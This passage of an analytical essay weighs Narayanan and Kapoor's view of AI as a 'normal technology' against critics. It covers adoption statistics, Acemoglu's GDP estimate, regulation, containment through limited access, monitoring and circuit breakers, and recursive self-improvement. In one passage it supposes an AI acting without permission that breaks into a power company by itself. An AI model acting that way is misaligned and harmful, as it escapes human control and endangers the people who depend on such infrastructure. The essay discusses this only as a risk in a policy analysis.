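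Institutions may adopt AI faster than they adopted electricity, because AI runs on phones and computers that people already own, whereas electricity needed power stations and wiring. An AI that could do office work could also plan some of the reorganisation that adoption requires. But managers would still have to agree to the plan, and somebody would have to renegotiate contracts and change laws.

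Radiology shows how an organisation can adopt AI eagerly without replacing its staff. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 per cent more radiologists than it had in 2016. But each of those models does only part of a radiologist's job, so the example is weaker evidence about an AI that could do all of it.

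### Access and use

People who say AI is spreading at record speed usually count everyone who has tried it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure how much people use it and what for, which gives very different figures.

| Who has tried or adopted AI | How much they use it |
|---|---|
| 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024 | They used it for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all work hours |
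| Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT | Almost a year after "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried them on a given day |
| Most US doctors used AI in 2024 | About 12 per cent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent in 2023 |
| 88 per cent of organisations used AI in 2025 | People did 5.7 per cent of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025 |

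The 88 per cent figure comes from Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026). The 5.7 per cent figure, from Todd's comparison, was higher than most forecasts, so use is growing faster than expected, though from a low base.

The survey behind the first row also found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Generative AI reached 40 per cent of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while the computer reached 20 per cent in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that the comparison leaves out hours of use. They add that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million, so its growth fell from about 50 million users a month to about 8 million.

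The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that search engines, social media and smartphones are closer comparisons, and that they took off within years. A survey of adults also misses the AI that companies build into their own software. Binder writes that generative AI has spread faster than the computer or the internet. That is probably true of access, since nobody had to buy a new machine or wait for a cable. But the headline comparisons don't count hours of use, so they don't show whether deep use has spread as fast.

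Instant access may also explain why the change feels so fast. In the 1990s, the internet was expensive and slow, so most people could put off deciding about it for years. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hears of a new use for AI now has to decide at once whether to try it.

Companies have spent heavily on AI, expecting deeper use. Corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, to about $582 billion, according to the AI Index. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year, about a sixth of that amount. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a Stanford study's conclusion that AI "is not yet paying its way". The investment may still pay off, since data centres should earn money for years.

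The wider US economy looked ordinary in the spring of 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* summarises the journalist Derek Thompson's findings, from *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), that growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

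AI could have raised productivity even if growth has only been average. Assuming that people get about 25 per cent more done in an hour when they use AI, the August 2024 survey implied a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. On the same assumption, the 5.7 per cent of tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 would make productivity about 1.4 per cent higher. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT came out, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which ordinary ups and downs in the economy could hide.

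### Acemoglu's 1 per cent

The best-known estimate of a small effect comes from Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. He calculated that AI would add about 1 per cent to US GDP over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI can profitably take on by the average cost saving on that work. In a made-up example, if AI takes on 5 per cent of the work and cuts its cost by 20 per cent, the economy gains 1 per cent.

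Binder objects that the estimate essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for a decade. This is a fair criticism of Acemoglu's inputs, and the result depends heavily on them. If AI took on 30 per cent of the work and halved its cost, the same multiplication would give 15 per cent. The rough figure for the end of 2025, 1.4 per cent, already exceeds Acemoglu's ten-year total. But that rough figure may be too high, because people who finish a task early don't always produce more.

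Binder's criticism is about what AI can do, but Acemoglu's total also depends on how much firms use it. A model that could do 30 per cent of the economy's work would add little if firms used it for only 5 per cent, so a low estimate can turn out right even if AI improves quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor are less conservative than Acemoglu, and place their own expectations about AI and jobs near the more aggressive end of the range among economists.

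### AGI as a new employee

Binder doubts that the history of electricity is a good guide to AGI. He expects AGI to spread through an economy the way newly arrived skilled workers do. A firm can hire an accountant without rebuilding its offices. It provides a computer, an email account and a manager, and an AGI could use all three. He also calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error", since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

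Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that firms don't trust new employees with everything either. A junior accountant can't approve large payments, and a new doctor works under supervision. They argue in the essay that any AI would have to prove itself in less important work before an organisation gave it serious decisions. An accountant can also lose their licence or go to prison for fraud, which gives an employer some protection that an AI doesn't offer.

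Their answer works better for the first AI in a profession than for the thousandth. Every new doctor has to train, whereas a firm can copy an AI that has passed its probation. Each copy would still have to learn how its new employer does things, and any hidden fault would be in all of them, which is a good reason for a long probation. Even so, each profession looks likely to adopt AI in years rather than the four decades that electricity took. The length of the delay also determines whether it is a "rounding error". If AGI arrived in 2030 and took five years to spread, Binder would be right to ignore the delay, but not if it lasted until 2070.

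Slow adoption in some professions may not matter much to his forecast of an industrial explosion. He points out that the explosion requires machines to take over construction, machining and assembly, whether or not they can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Several of the essay's best examples of caution come from hospitals, courts and insurance. Building sites and factories also have safety rules, but a factory can test a new robot with no members of the public nearby.

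### Competition and regulation

Binder also argues that governments couldn't hold back an automated economy for long. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave up the robots and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to give them up, every other country would be tempted to get rich by using them, and he argues that at least one would.

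Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation usually copes with competitive pressure to neglect safety. Meat packers, mine owners and steamboat companies once cut corners to compete because other people suffered the harm, and they stopped when laws made them pay for it. Among driverless car companies, the cautious Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that regulation has worked less well for social media, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product.

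They see little reason for countries to race either, because a country that uses unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare AI to nuclear technology. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons, but not nuclear power stations, and in many countries fear of accidents held nuclear power back.

An automated economy resembles both, because the same factories could make tractors or missiles. If Binder's estimate is right, a country that refused the robots would fall far behind within a few years, which never happened to a country that refused to build reactors. The case for slow adoption is therefore strongest for ordinary products. But Binder's argument has a gap. A small country that accepted the robots would need machine tools and advanced chips, and it might wait a long time if the few countries that make these refused to sell them.

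### Who doesn't have to wait

Slow diffusion delays any effect that needs many willing adopters, such as cheaper legal advice for everybody, but a disaster might need only one. Suppose each of 100 firms independently has a 5 per cent chance each year of giving AI control of something dangerous. About half of them would take more than 13 years to do it, but the chance that at least one does it in the first year is over 99 per cent. The true chance would be lower because real firms share laws and insurers, but the average rate of adoption would still be a poor guide to how soon the most reckless firm acts.

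A state at war is one likely exception to slow adoption. A government that fears defeat can suspend its own rules and accept mistakes that a hospital would not. The American use of Maven in Iran shows how fast an army can act on software's advice. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explicitly excludes military AI but acknowledges that it is a concern.

A company that uses AI internally doesn't have to persuade the public either. Anthropic can use a new model in its own research before any customer sees it, and METR's estimate suggests that this has already sped the company up. Old habits and the need to reorganise can still slow adoption, but only one organisation has to change, and its managers are keen to. Slow diffusion is therefore a weak objection to the claim that AI will speed up AI research, though a much stronger one to the claim that hospitals and builders will use the results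 straight away.

An AI acting without permission wouldn't have to wait for institutions to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their 2026 reply to Thompson that an attacker doesn't need to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same is true of an AI that breaks into a power company by itself. Slow adoption would still give some protection, because an AI has fewer machines and bank accounts to take over if few institutions have connected it to them.

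### Power and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to such dangers is to limit an AI's power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. Like Katja Grace, they think people today owe their power to accumulated technology and knowledge, so the relevant comparison is between AI and people who have AI to help them. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but propose to stop that capability from turning into dangerous power. An organisation could give each AI only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of control.

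They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. oliviahelens replies that people who use AI will keep up with AI by definition, since any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in them. In chess, teams of humans and computers once beat computers alone, but by about 2013 the human added nothing. Mathematics may be going the same way. For most of OpenAI's October results, the human supplied only a single prompt. A company still decided what to ask and what to publish, which is the kind of power the authors care about. That power will be harder to keep if people can no longer judge the answers.

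They recommend resilience against whatever gets past these controls, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include paying experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer this to nonproliferation, their term for restricting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, and they estimate that downloadable models are only months behind the best. If a few companies held all the powerful models, one theft could defeat the policy. Governments have also overreached before, as when the United States tried in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

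Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, and Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. This is true of copying a finished model but less true of training the best ones, which takes advanced chips that few factories can make. A delay of a few months would also be worth more if AI progress sped up sharply. Resilience works only if governments pay for it, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have mostly failed to do so. "AI as Normal Technology" also acknowledges that making models widely available helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could release something uncontrollable if it isn't.

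### How the authors have revised their view

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their forecast less than their attitude to AI that improves itself. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and that it couldn't remove obstacles outside the AI anyway. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement happened. By July 2026, this condition was part of the main argument. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He added that he wasn't very worried about it, because nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

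In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). It will regularly test whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of self-improvement. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but think people and organisations will limit the pace of change.

They now treat the obstacles as something to reform as well as a reason to expect delay. For example, they ask whether regulators could speed up clinical trials that would hold up an AI-designed drug for years. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to driverless cars. If such reforms succeed, AI could spread faster than the 2025 essay predicted. People would get its benefits sooner, but governments would have less time to build the defences the authors recommend.
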